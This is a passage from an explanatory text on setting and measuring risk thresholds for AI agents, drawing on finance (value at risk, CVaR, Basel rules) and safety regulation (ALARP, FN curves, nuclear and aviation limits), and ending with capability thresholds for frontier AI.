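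Shared faults considerably change the chance of at least one violation in a year. Suppose the service leaks data only when a fault occurs, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes 1% of that day's tasks leak. A day with the fault then has 10,000 leaks. The average is still ten a day, or 1 in 100,000 tasks, as before. If the failures were independent, at least one leak in a year would be practically certain, but with the shared fault the chance is only 31%.

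The service therefore looks safer by its yearly violation probability, although it causes just as many leaks on average, and in bulk. The yearly limit of 1 in 1,000 has the same weakness. A fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a year meets the limit whether it leaks one record or 10,000. If it leaks 10,000, the average rate per task is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, about 10,000 times what the independent calculation allowed. An organisation can't convert between yearly limits and limits per task until it knows roughly how failures cluster, and it needs the tail-loss threshold to account for the clusters' size.

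Correlation also weakens safeguards. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 1% of tasks, and a second agent reviews its actions and misses 5% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer's misses are independent of whatever caused the first agent's error, 0.05% of tasks end in harm. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model and has the same misunderstanding, it may miss nearly all of the harmful actions, leaving the rate close to 1%.

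### A risk budget for the whole organisation

Kaptein and colleagues propose a single budget for all of an organisation's agents. Before each step, every rule assigns the proposed action a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the action breaks that rule. If the scores are r₁, r₂ and so on, the combined score is:

v = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

If two rules give scores of 0.1 and 0.2, v is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. This is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule if breaches of the two rules are independent, given everything that has happened so far. The paper never states this assumption. Without it, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.2, if every action that breaks the first rule also breaks the second, to 0.3, if no action breaks both.

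The gap widens with more rules. Twenty rules that each give a score of 0.02 produce a combined score of 0.33, but if all twenty respond to the same danger, the right answer is 0.02. Overlap is likely in practice. In the paper's examples, the rules about human approval and leaking data both respond to external messages. The authors acknowledge that many low scores can add up to block an action that no single rule would block. If every rule gives only 0 or 1, as in most of their examples, the problem disappears, because v is then 1 whenever any rule gives a 1.

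The organisation then maximises expected utility across the fleet while keeping the expected sum of the tasks' final scores within a budget B. This has the same form as the admissibility rule, except that B limits an expected number of violations instead of a probability. Expected numbers can be added whether or not tasks fail independently, so a shared fault doesn't invalidate the sum. But the sum doesn't show whether violations are clustered. A budget of 0.1 permits both a 10% chance of one violation and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 violations.

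The unit of exposure also affects how many violations a given B allows. In the paper, a B of 0.1 means tolerating an expected 0.1 violating tasks "at any moment". If this refers to the tasks running at that moment, and each takes ten minutes, the fleet goes through 144 sets of tasks a day, so a B of 0.1 allows about 14 expected violations daily.

A more serious problem is that the paper defines a task's final score as the score at its last step. The paper's rule against leaks gives a positive score only when the proposed action sends data outside the organisation. If an agent emails confidential data and then saves a file, the rule gives the last step a score of 0, and the leak doesn't count against the budget. An organisation that adopts the scheme should count a task as a violation if any of its steps is a violation.

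The paper reports no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company two of the authors belong to, but says the product uses the scores only to indicate severity, because nobody has yet checked them against actual violation rates. Until someone does, the sum of the scores is an index of severity rather than an expected number of violations, and B is a limit on that index. The paper also doesn't specify which tasks to stop once the budget runs out.

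### Absolute and marginal risk

The limits so far apply to absolute risk, the total risk of running the policy. Marginal risk is the difference between that risk and a baseline. The distinction matters if the refund agent would replace employees who already leak data in 1 task in 50,000. An agent that leaks data in 1 task in 80,000 would fail an absolute limit of 1 in 100,000, so the organisation would keep the employees, who leak data more often.

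Marginal risk can also be easier to estimate. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, because evaluating either one separately requires correct answers that are often unavailable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, mostly from historical frequencies, and then estimates how much the models add. This works for cyberattacks, which happened long before language models existed, but an AI system escaping human control has no such baseline.

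Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also warn that the right baseline is often unclear. It could be the world without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. The last two change with every release, and this can let risk grow without any release failing. Suppose the first version of an agent causes 1 violation per 100,000 tasks, and each new version uses up the whole increase that the rule allows over the version before it:

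| New versions released | Increase of 10% allowed each time | Increase of 0.1 allowed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 3.0 |

Every version passes under either rule. Stating the allowed increase as an absolute amount rather than a percentage slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the organisation compared every version with the first one and allowed a total increase of 0.5, the fifth new version would fail under the percentage rule and the sixth under the absolute rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially, as it does in the middle column. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers were inconsistent about whether their baseline included AI models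 already on the market, and asks them to make this clear.

Competitors' models make the baseline even harder to control. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

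Companies defend such clauses by arguing that their own safeguards achieve less once a riskier model is available. This may be true for deliberate misuse if criminals know about the riskier model and can easily switch to it. The argument is weaker for accidents, which Williams and colleagues expect to increase with the number of users. Suppose two companies each handle a million tasks a day, one with 10 accidents and the other with 30. If the first relaxes its safeguards and has 20 accidents, it is still safer than the second, but the combined daily total has risen from 40 to 50. The company itself judges whether that increase is meaningful. Outsiders would find that judgement hard to check, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider it assessed below 25% on stating risk tolerances that external parties can verify.

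European transport regulation has a stricter form of marginal risk. The GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Risk therefore can't drift upwards over a series of new versions, and any improvement becomes the new standard. The total risk can still rise if more of the systems are in use, so an organisation that relies on marginal risk also needs an absolute limit on the total.

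## Measuring and capping tail loss

A violation threshold limits how often violations occur, regardless of how large the losses are. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of losing 10, another has a 1% chance of losing 10,000, and neither loses anything otherwise. If each of these losses breaks a constraint, both policies have a violation probability of 1%, so they either both pass or both fail at any ε. CVaR, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, distinguishes them. Those cases consist of the 1% with the loss and another 4% with no loss, so the CVaR is 0.01 × 10 / 0.05, or 2, for the first policy and 2,000 for the second.

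A tail-loss threshold isn't enough by itself either. If a third policy breaks a constraint in 30% of cases and loses 1 each time, every case in its worst 5% loses 1, so its tail loss is 1. It would pass almost any κ despite breaking the constraint so often. This matters most when the constraint protects something the loss figures undervalue, such as customers' privacy.

### Value at risk and diversification

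Banks used to control large losses with value at risk, the point at which the worst cases begin. Both policies with a 1% chance of a loss have a 95% value at risk of zero, because 99% of cases involve no loss. A cap on value at risk is equivalent to a violation threshold. For example, capping the 95% value at risk at 10 is the same as capping the chance of losing more than 10 at 5%. The banks' experience is therefore good evidence of what happens when an organisation limits only the probability of a bad outcome.

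*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) calls a risk measure "coherent" if it has four properties. If one policy never loses more than another, its risk should be no higher (monotonicity). Adding a guaranteed loss of 10 should raise the risk by 10 (translation invariance), and doubling every loss should double the risk (positive homogeneity). The risk of two activities together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity). CVaR has all four properties, but value at risk lacks subadditivity.

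Suppose an organisation runs two agents, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 in a year. The agents might fail independently, or they might be copies that always fail together.

| | One agent | Two independent agents | Two agents that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% | 4% |
| Value at risk (95%) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR (worst 5%) | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

Value at risk ranks the copies that fail together as safer than the independent agents, although the copies can lose 200 at once in 4% of years and the independent agents in only 0.16%. CVaR reverses this ranking. Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made the same complaint about banks, that value at risk can discourage diversification and that a firm can't use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. A firm can use CVaR for this, because if each agent has a tail loss of at most 80,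 the tail loss of the pair is at most 160, however their failures are related. The organisation can therefore give each team its own κ and know that the total is capped.

### How a limit on probability can make the worst losses larger

The policies so far have been fixed, but an organisation that searches for the best policy under a limit may find one that meets the limit in an undesirable way. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, analysed an investor who maximises expected utility, but whose probability of ending with wealth below a set floor must stay under a limit such as 1%. They assumed a market in which the investor can buy protection against any outcome, and protection against the worst outcomes costs the most.

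The investor's best plan divides outcomes into three groups. When markets do well, the investor invests much like someone with no limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys just enough protection to end exactly at the floor. In the worst 1% of outcomes, where the limit permits a shortfall, the investor buys no protection. The limit counts small and ruinous shortfalls the same, so the cheapest choice is to allow them where protection is most expensive. Paying for protection in the middle group leaves the investor with less wealth in the worst markets than an investor with no limit would have.

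Something similar can happen with an AI policy when safeguards are limited. Suppose the company that runs the refund agent has 40 hours of reviewers' time a month. Without review, small incidents would occur in 3% of months and cost 20 each, and a serious incident would occur in another 1% of months and cost 500. The reviewers have time either to prevent all the small incidents or to reduce the cost of the serious one to 100. A month violates the constraint if the company loses more than 10.

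| Reviewers work on | Expected loss | Violation probability | Tail loss (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The serious incident | 1.6 | 4% | 32 |
| The small incidents | 5.0 | 1% | 100 |

With no thresholds, the company would assign its reviewers to the serious incident. Setting ε at 2% forces it to move them to the small incidents, which raises both its average loss and its worst loss. Adding a κ of 50 rules out that plan too, so the company must find more reviewer hours or use its fallback. 80 hours would be enough to cover both kinds of incident, giving a violation probability of 1% and a tail loss of 20.

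Basak and Shapiro's own remedy was a cap on the expected shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices and counted over all outcomes, rather than a cap on CVaR. Under this cap, the investor still accepts losses in the worst markets, but smaller ones than an investor with no limit. They considered a measure close to CVaR but chose theirs because it more clearly separates the effect of limiting an average from that of limiting a probability. Their finding therefore supports counting the size of losses but is not a direct test of κ.

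The finding also depends on a market model in which prices move without sudden jumps. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds jumps and finds that they push the investor towards protecting against all bad outcomes, which lessens the problem. It also finds that an investor who underestimates the risk of jumps will fail to meet the limit.

### The Basel Committee's change of measure

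In the 2008 financial crisis, banks did not have enough capital to absorb their trading losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, later decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, its name for CVaR. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) criticizes value at risk for failing to capture tail risk and for giving banks an incentive to take on more of it. For example, a trader who sells insurance against a very unlikely crash collects a premium every year but adds nothing to value at risk as long as the crash is less likely than the cut-off.

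The old rules used the 99% value at risk, and the new ones use the 97.5% expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The new standard is no laxer despite its lower percentage. If losses follow a normal distribution, value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and expected shortfall is 2.34, so a bank with ordinary risks needs about as much capital as before. Expected shortfall exceeds value at risk by more when extreme losses are more common. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of such losses, value at risk is 4.54 and expected shortfall is 5.04 in units of the distribution's scale, a difference of 11%.

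The Committee made two other changes that are relevant to AI. Banks must calibrate the calculation to a period of severe market stress, because an average over quiet years would be too low when the capital is needed. They may not use their own models for securitised products (bundles of loans sold as securities), because the Committee doubted that those models could capture the risks. An organisation could likewise refuse to rely on a calculated tail loss wherever it doubts that its scenario generator produces the worst cases.

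Under rules published by the Bank for International Settlements, banks that use their own models must calculate expected shortfall every day and hold capital to match. A bank with a higher figure needs more capital but can keep trading, so the measure works more like a capital charge for tail loss than a cap like κ. *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the European Commission had adopted changes to soften the rules' effect for three years from January 2027, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission acted because of competition from banks in countries that had not yet adopted the rules, not because it doubted expected shortfall. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the relief has done little to encourage European banks to use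 their own models.

### Calculating CVaR and enforcing a cap

CVaR seems awkward to control, because the tail has to be located before its losses can be averaged, and it moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to do both at once. Write t for the tail share, such as 0.05, and c for a trial cut-off. Then:

CVaR = the lowest value, over all c, of c + E[max(loss − c, 0)] / t

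The second term is the amount by which each loss exceeds the cut-off, averaged over all cases and divided by the tail share. For the refund agent described at the start, a cut-off of 0 gives 38, a cut-off of 5 gives 5 + (0.03 × 15 + 0.01 × 95) / 0.05 = 33, and a cut-off of 20 gives 36. The lowest is 33, which matches the tail loss calculated earlier by listing the worst cases.

The formula works because raising the cut-off c by 1 adds 1 to the first term and takes P(loss > c) / t off the second. The total therefore falls while more than 5% of cases exceed c, and rises once fewer than 5% do. Its minimum is at the value at risk, so the calculation finds that value too.

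A policy meets the ceiling if at least one cut-off brings the expression down to κ or below, so a program can search for the policy and the cut-off together. With a finite list of scenarios, and losses that are linear in the quantities being chosen, this is a linear programming problem. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, used the method to maximise expected return under CVaR caps, which are the tail-loss half of the admissibility rule, and tested it on a portfolio of large American shares. The method is useful when an organisation is training a policy, dividing up reviewers' time or choosing how often to use each policy in a mix, but it isn't needed to compare three finished policies.

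A cap on CVaR also caps value at risk, since the average loss beyond a cut-off can't be lower than the cut-off. If the cap κ is 25 and the tail share is 5%, the chance of losing more than 25 is at most 5%.

Test results are usually a list of separate outcomes, often with many identical ones. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), Rockafellar and Uryasev extended CVaR to such cases and showed that it remains coherent. Duffey's printed formula, which includes every loss equal to the cut-off in its average, is least accurate when most cases have no loss. For the two policies with a 1% chance of a loss, the cut-off is zero, so the formula averages over every case and gives 0.1 and 100 instead of 2 and 2,000.

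### Choosing the tail share and κ

A value of κ means nothing without a tail share. The refund agent's tail loss depends heavily on how much of the distribution the organisation averages:

| Tail share | Tail loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | −7.1 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 5% | 33 |
| 2% | 60 |
| 1% | 100 |

CVaR equals the expected loss at a 100% share and approaches the worst possible loss as the share shrinks. The same policy passes a κ of 25 at a 10% share but fails it at 5%. Duffey's example uses 5% and the Basel rules use 2.5%, but there is no special reason to think either number is right for AI.

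The period and number of tasks over which tail loss is measured matter as much as the share of worst outcomes it averages. Suppose each leak causes a loss of 100 in the earlier service, which handles a million tasks a day and leaks data in 1 of every 100,000. The tail loss for a single task is 0.00001 × 100 / 0.05, or 0.02, which looks negligible. Over a year it is at least 365,000, because an average year has 3,650 leaks and the average loss in the worst years can't be lower than the overall average. An organisation that cares about the total should measure tail loss over a year for the whole fleet, especially when copies fail together.

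κ limits the average loss in the tail, so an organisation that sets κ at the largest loss it can survive may still suffer a larger one. The refund agent's tail loss of 33, for example, is an average that includes a leak costing 100. A company that would go bankrupt at a loss of 50 could set κ at 50, approve the agent and still face a 1% chance of bankruptcy each month. A company that must avoid a particular level of loss should set a violation threshold for that level and use κ to limit the general size of bad outcomes.

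Another problem is that ordinary earnings can offset rare harms when loss is defined as utility with the sign reversed, as in Duffey's framework. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of losing 100. Its worst-5% tail loss is 20 if it otherwise earns nothing, 12 if it otherwise earns 10, and only 4 if it otherwise earns 20. The leak is equally likely and equally harmful in each case, but the earnings in the other four percentage points of the tail offset it. This is reasonable for a bank, which can cover losses from its earnings, but less so when the people harmed get none of the earnings. An organisation that wants to limit harm to others should measure that harm separately, with zero as its lowest value, and apply κ to that measure.

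### Rare catastrophes

An average over the worst 5% of cases can also hide a catastrophe. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100,000. This adds 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1 to the expected loss. It adds only 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 to the tail loss, because the catastrophe is averaged with about 50,000 times as many milder cases. If the policy's tail loss is otherwise 20 and κ is 25, the total is 22 and the policy passes.

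If losses are never negative, a loss of x, where x is above κ, can have a probability of up to t × κ / x. With t at 5% and κ at 25, the limit is 1.25 / x, so a loss of 100,000 can pass if its probability is at most 1 in 80,000. A loss ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. Anyone who thinks one disaster with 1,000 victims is worse than 1,000 accidents with one victim each will find this proportional limit too lenient.

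The most direct remedy is to average over a smaller share of cases. The catastrophe then contributes much more:

| Tail share | Contribution of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 |

A cap on a very small share of the worst outcomes misses ordinary bad ones, such as months with many wrong refunds. An organisation can avoid this by using several caps at once, for example one on the worst 5% and another on the worst 0.01%. Krokhmal and colleagues suggest such combinations as a way to shape the whole distribution of losses. But a cap on the worst 0.01% is useful only if those losses are estimated accurately, and most test suites contain few cases that rare. In a simulation of 200,000 runs, the number Duffey used, a one-in-a-million event has about an 82% chance of never appearing.

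A second option is a separate violation threshold for catastrophes. The organisation might require that the chance of losing more than 10,000 in a year be at most one in ten million, whatever the average loss. This requirement would reject the policy above. It is simple to state, and the evidence for it need not come from the same tests as the rest of the evidence. For example, an engineer may be able to show that the agent has no access to the systems it would need to cause the catastrophe. Its weakness, which value at risk shares, is that it treats a loss of 10,001 the same as a loss of ten million.

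Safety regulators use a third method, which sets a limit for every size of loss. A frequency-severity curve, often called an FN curve, shows how many times a year accidents of at least a given size occur. The size is usually the number of deaths, n, and both axes are logarithmic. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, describe how a straight line on the same graph can serve as the limit:

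C(n) = L / n^α

L is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and α determines how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. A system passes if its curve is on or below the limit for every number of deaths n. If L is 1 per year and α is 1, accidents that kill at least 10 people may happen once in 10 years, and those that kill at least 100 may happen once in 100 years.

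Whether the policy with the one-in-a-million loss of 100,000 passes depends on the slope. Suppose two lines both allow a loss of 100 with a yearly probability of 1%. If α is 1, the line allows a loss of 100,000 with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the policy passes. If α is 2, the line allows it with a probability of only 1 in 100 million, and the policy fails by a factor of 100.

A CVaR cap already implies a line with α equal to 1, because the limit of 1.25 / x has the same form. A frequency-severity limit therefore adds protection only if it is steeper or lower than the one that κ provides. (Evans and Verlander also object that such lines can give inconsistent judgements, which is part of a wider dispute about whether limits of this kind are rational.)

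For most organisations, it seems best to keep the 5% cap for ordinary bad outcomes and add a separate threshold for each catastrophe they can name. A steep line is worth the extra work when losses can come in many sizes and no single level marks the start of a catastrophe.

### Heavy tails and unbounded losses

Some losses have no natural upper limit, and large ones may be common enough to dominate the average. A simple model of this is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of losing more than x is 1 / x^a for any x above 1. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail:

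| a | Value at risk (95%) | CVaR (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 1.1 | 15 | 168 |
| 1 | 20 | Infinite |

As a falls from 1.5 to 1.1, value at risk doubles and CVaR rises more than sevenfold. At a = 1, the average loss in the tail is infinite, so the policy fails any κ, although value at risk is only 20. The policy would still pass a frequency-severity line with L and α both equal to 1, since its curve lies exactly on the line. Such a line limits how often losses of each size can occur, which isn't enough to limit their sum.

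*Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) extended the theory of coherent risk measures to all random variables, including losses with no finite average. In practice, an organisation may fail to notice that it faces such a loss. Any finite set of test runs has a finite average, so the calculated CVaR will always be finite and might pass the threshold. An estimate that keeps rising as the organisation adds more runs is a warning sign.

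Real losses have a limit, if only because a company can't lose more than it owns, but the tail loss then depends on where the organisation sets that limit. For the Pareto distribution with a = 1, the tail loss is 236 if losses are capped at a million and 375 if they are capped at a billion. The company's own worth is the wrong cap when the damage falls on other people, because the harm to them can far exceed what the company could pay. If nobody can justify a particular cap, a CVaR figure isn't reliable enough to be the basis for approving the policy, and the organisation would do better to restrict what the agent can reach so that the largest possible loss is known.

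### Harms that don't share a scale

All these calculations assume that losses are numbers on one scale. An AI policy may cost money, injure people and deprive others of their rights, and the organisation has to price these harms to add them up. Suppose it measures losses in thousands of dollars and counts a death as 10,000, or ten million dollars. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone then has a worst-5% tail loss of 0.001 × 10,000 / 0.05, or 200. So does a policy with a 1% chance of losing a million dollars and no chance of killing anyone. If κ is 250, both policies pass, and the organisation chooses the one that earns more.

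The alternative is to measure each kind of harm in its own unit, such as deaths, people whose records leak, or money, and give each its own tail threshold. A strict enough cap on deaths then excludes the first policy, however much money it makes. The organisation can also explain these limits more easily to the people they protect, who may not accept any price for a death.

Subadditivity gives another reason to use separate caps. Suppose the tail loss is at most 0.01 for deaths and at most 100 for money. If someone later decides that a death counts as 10,000, the combined tail loss is at most 0.01 × 10,000 + 100, or 200. Separate caps limit the combined loss in this way whatever prices are chosen, while a single combined cap only weakly limits deaths if the price used for a death was too low. The limit from separate caps will often be looser than necessary, because the worst cases for money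 may not be the worst cases for deaths.

Each separate cap can rule out more policies, including one that slightly exceeds the cap on financial loss but is much safer for people. Separate caps also don't remove the need to compare harms. If the organisation could save one more life by relaxing its cap on financial loss, keeping the cap implies a view about what a life is worth, just as a violation threshold implies how much the organisation would give up to avoid a violation.

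Tail thresholds are least suited to rights violations. If an agent refuses refunds to customers because of their ethnicity, it is hard to say what the average loss in the worst 5% of cases would measure, and a low average wouldn't excuse the refusals. A violation threshold suits such cases better because it counts each breach without requiring anyone to judge its size. Tail thresholds are more useful for harms whose size can be counted, such as deaths, leaked records and dollars.

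## How strict the thresholds should be, and who sets them

After an organisation has decided which harms to limit by frequency and which by size, it has to choose values for ε and κ. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and ships have been choosing such numbers for decades. Koessler and colleagues reviewed their methods and found that most regulators copy a limit from another industry or country. Some start from the risks people already accept in everyday life, and only a few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

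### Copying another industry

Under American aviation guidance from 1988, the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

An organisation that adopts one of these numbers must also use its unit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* applies the British levels to the yearly risk of death for one person outside the site. If 50,000 people each faced a risk at the upper level, about five would die each year. Koessler and colleagues quote the levels "per plant-year", which a reader could take to mean the chance that a plant kills anyone at all.

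The aviation figure of one in a billion is just as sensitive to whether it applies per hour or per task. The service that runs 1,000 copies of an agent and handles a million tasks a day can expect one catastrophic failure in 114 years if the limit applies to each hour that a copy runs, but one every 2.7 years if it applies to each task.

Regulators also accept very different yearly probabilities of an accident that kills 1,000 people, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat 1 in a billion as unacceptable. An organisation could therefore justify a wide range of values for ε by choosing which regulator to copy.

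A borrowed limit may also cover a different number of dangers. American rocket launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI developer listed 20 ways to misuse its model and applied a borrowed limit of 1 in 10,000 to each, it would allow a total risk of up to 1 in 500.

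### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries use two risk levels, as British nuclear regulation does, and require the operator to keep reducing any risk between them until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk usually meets this standard when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle comes from a 1974 British workplace safety law.

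Suppose the company with the refund agent sets an upper level of 1% a month for the risk of a customer-record leak and a lower level of 0.01%. The agent's risk is 0.5% a month, and a leak costs $100,000. A new filter would cost $1,000 a month and reduce the risk to 0.1%, which would prevent an expected loss of $400 a month. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the filter. Under ALARP, the company must buy it unless $1,000 is grossly disproportionate to $400.

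Duffey's rule has no such duty, so with ε at 1% the agent passes and the company has no reason to pay for the filter. An organisation could add the duty by, for example, adopting any safeguard that costs less than three times the harm it prevents. This is the same as charging itself three times the actual loss for each leak. ALARP therefore combines the two methods compared earlier, with a fixed upper limit and a penalty below it.

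Critics say that "grossly disproportionate" is vague, and that the principle can make companies too cautious and discourage innovation. The vagueness is a problem when an AI company judges itself, because it could call any expensive safeguard disproportionate. A published multiple, such as three, would at least let outsiders check its decisions.

### Risks that people already accept

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as the involuntary risks they accept for similar benefits. British regulators later took a similar approach by looking at the risks of common activities such as driving.

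Suppose drivers accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a car each year. By Starr's ratio, they would accept an annual risk of only 1 in 10 million from someone else's AI system that benefited them as much. That is a thousandth of the British upper level for nuclear power, which is also an involuntary risk. The two methods can therefore set very different limits.

Starr's method also assumes that people know the risks they run and could avoid them, but many people drive because they have no other way to get to work. The assumption is even weaker for AI, because someone whose hospital is shut down by a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Past behaviour can show that a proposed limit is out of line with the risks of ordinary life, but not that the people affected have agreed to it.

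### Expected harm weighed against benefit

A third approach is to work out how much risk the benefits are worth. In the worked decision above, the aggressive policy gained about 27 units for each additional violation, so an organisation should set ε high enough to allow that policy only if it values preventing a violation at less than about 27 units.

If the organisation repeats this calculation for every new policy, ε no longer affects the decision, which depends only on the penalty assigned to a violation. The threshold matters only if the organisation sets it in advance and keeps to it. Koessler and colleagues similarly distinguish between defining a threshold and using it. They say that a regulator should always count benefits when it defines the threshold, and they read the common guidance that benefits should not excuse an unacceptable risk as applying when it uses the threshold. A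 company that has already built a profitable system has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, and a limit fixed beforehand makes this harder.

The maritime industry has come closest to calculating thresholds systematically. Its regulators used company revenue as a measure of benefit, worked out aviation's revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Suppose, with invented figures, that aviation has one death for every $2 billion of revenue. A shipping company with $100 million in annual revenue could then run a risk of 0.05 expected deaths a year.

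This would work badly for AI. An AI company with revenue of $20 billion would be allowed a risk of ten expected deaths a year, while a developer that gave its model away would be allowed none, however useful the model was. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and for harms nobody can quantify.

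Under uncertainty, an organisation may set ε too low and lose benefits, or too high and allow harm. If it considers allowing harm worse, it should add a safety margin. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

### Choosing κ

There are fewer precedents for κ. Risk management standards describe a method called risk-bearing capacity, which estimates how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. The method makes sense only for losses the organisation bears itself. Otherwise, a company with $10 billion in reserves could set κ far higher than a small company that does the same work.

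An organisation can instead derive κ from limits it finds easier to judge. Suppose the most risk it would accept is a 4% chance of losing 20 and a 1% chance of losing 100. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is then (0.04 × 20 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.05, or 36, so κ should be 36. The organisation still has to justify both limits, but people can discuss them more easily than an average over a tail.

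### Asking the people affected

The methods so far include the people who bear the risk only as sources of data. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some researchers have proposed public input or panels of affected groups for AI, especially for harms that are hard to express as risks. But few organisations systematically involve the people affected, and the methods for doing so are still limited.

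Consultation is most useful for questions of value. Members of the public can say whether they would accept one leak in 20,000 tasks if their refunds arrived two days sooner, and whether some people deserve more protection than others. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, a rule that a calculation of average harm would not produce. Consultation can therefore help to set ε, but the public can't judge whether the agent really leaks data in only one task in 20,000, so someone else has to estimate the violation probability.

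Deciding whom to ask is also hard. American nuclear regulators count the people within 50 miles of a plant when they assess the risk to society. A model that anyone can use over the internet can contribute to harm in any country, so most of the people at risk will be outside whatever group a company or government consults.

### What is different about general-purpose AI

The nuclear limits are useful partly because engineers can estimate the risk they limit. In 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the probability of a reactor accident by combining the probabilities that individual parts would fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that such methods work when engineers can specify the possible failures in advance. This is harder for a general-purpose AI system, because it operates in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque and its errors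 may not be visible in its output. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

Other industries also had time to learn from accidents. Aviation's safety record comes from decades of investigating crashes, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. A developer might then have no chance to correct a limit that was too lax.

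It is also less clear which harms to attribute to the system. If a criminal uses a model to write a fraudulent email, the developer, the company that sold access and the criminal all contributed to the loss. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold could cover only direct effects, which would include harm to users and harm caused by malicious users but exclude harm to workers whom AI replaces. If two companies counted different harms, they could report the same risk and mean different things.

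These difficulties are much smaller for a company that deploys AI for one purpose than for a developer of general models. The company with the refund agent knows which tools the agent has and how many tasks it handles, and it can count leaks. It can choose an ε for leaks and compare it with the measured rate. The developer of the underlying model can't list the ways customers will use it, let alone estimate the risk of each.

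### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) avoid the problem by using capability thresholds. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in nine of twelve published safety policies. Ziosi and colleagues reported in 2026 that these thresholds are still the most common risk acceptance criterion in frontier AI.

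In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed combining capability thresholds with risk thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold. The developer would base its decisions mainly on this threshold, because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

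They saw several advantages in having a risk threshold in the background. It lets a developer apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds might accidentally allow far more risk in one area than in the other. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because it specifies how much risk they must remove but not how to remove it.

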